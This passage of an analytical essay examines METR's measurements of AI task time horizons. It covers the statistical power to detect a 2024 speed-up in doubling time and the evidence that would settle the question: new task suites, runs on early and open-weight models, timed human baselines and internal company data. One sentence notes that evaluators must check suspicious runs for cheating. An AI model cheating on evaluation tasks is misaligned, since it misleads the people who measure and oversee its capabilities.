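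If models scatter around the trend by half a doubling and the break is at the end of April 2024, the test needs about 12 models before the break and 14 after it to have a 90% chance of detecting a fall in the doubling time from seven months to four. That chance is somewhat lower if the result must hold at every date, and error from the choice of tasks also reduces it. The three developers probably made only about 26 main releases in those years, so losing any of the early models could leave too few for the test.

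A one-time jump at Claude 3.7 Sonnet or o3 would fall inside the later period and steepen its slope, and adding more tasks to the test wouldn't fix this. Allowing for a jump in the middle of that period roughly doubles the slope's standard error, making it too large to exclude a doubling time of seven months. Models from 2026 are better for ruling out a jump in early 2025, but a second speed-up could then also explain the result.

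### The data that would help most

An independently built task suite covering models from 2022 to 2026 would provide the most useful new evidence, because every reanalysis of METR's horizons depends on the same tasks. Epoch AI says the limiting factor in its own study was a shortage of benchmarks that span enough model releases, and it would like more such benchmarks outside programming and mathematics.

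Such a suite would have to be large. Time horizons from GPT-3.5's 36 seconds to 40 hours span 12 doublings, and measuring the models at either end takes tasks about two doublings beyond that range, which makes 16 doublings in all. Ten unrelated task families per doubling would make 160 families, twice as many as TH1.1 has. Spreading them evenly would also make it easier to check whether the easy stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes is a feature of METR's tasks or of AI models generally.

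Running early models on newer suites is almost as valuable, and it is the most urgent because developers are withdrawing those models. TH1.1 has no results for models older than GPT-4. METR tested o1-preview and a March 2023 version of GPT-4 on the new tasks, using its old software, before OpenAI withdrew both models. Outsiders can no longer repeat those runs. Developers that still hold the weights of withdrawn models could give an evaluator private access to them, much as Anthropic gave METR access to internal data.

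Models with downloadable weights, such as GPT-2, are a partial substitute, since no developer can withdraw them. METR has already measured DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, several Qwen models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking. Anyone could run open models from 2022 onwards on a new task suite and look for a bend in the time-horizon trend. Open models lag behind the frontier, and some were trained on the outputs of closed models, so a bend might appear later and look different. But if they showed no bend, it would be hard to argue that the methods behind the 2024 speed-up had spread widely.

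According to METR's results page, the roughly 1,000 runs for one model should take about a day, but an evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, partly because people have to check suspicious runs for cheating. At that rate, evaluating 26 models one after another would take half a year to a year.

If the estimated human times for the longest tasks are too high, the doubling time could appear to be shrinking when it isn't. Measured times for long tasks would therefore help test for a shrinking doubling time. They matter less for testing whether there was a break in 2024, when the best models had horizons of minutes. METR had measured times for 6 of the 14 tasks of eight hours or more on TH1, but for only 5 of 31 on TH1.1. Based on the error sizes in METR's March note, an expert's estimate is typically off by a factor of 2.9, while the average of four successful attempts is off by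 a factor of 1.5.

Four attempts at each of the 26 untimed tasks would take more than 800 hours of skilled work. That is affordable, and it could still be done next year. But paying for more attempts may not be enough. METR sometimes estimates a task's length because nobody who tried the task finished it.

Including models that set no record would take the least work, because much of the data already exists. TH1 has results for 16 such models. Using them would remove the bias towards lucky models and give a more accurate estimate of the scatter. It would not correct any error in the tasks, and models that were far behind the frontier when they came out would add little information about it.

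METR could also release the individual human attempts it already holds, with anonymous labels showing who attempted which task. Analysts could then estimate each person's speed together with each task's length, and check ErnestScribbler's suspicion that METR gave harder tasks to stronger professionals. These data are unlikely to support a constant seven-month doubling time, though, because correcting for such a bias would make recent growth look faster.

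Records of AI use inside companies would provide the most realistic test, but they start too late to show what happened in 2024. Naam compares an extrapolated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026 with horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google, derived from internal figures. OpenAI's series is useful for measuring growth rates only from June 2026. If the companies keep publishing these figures, the data could show by 2028 whether horizons on real research work also double every four months.
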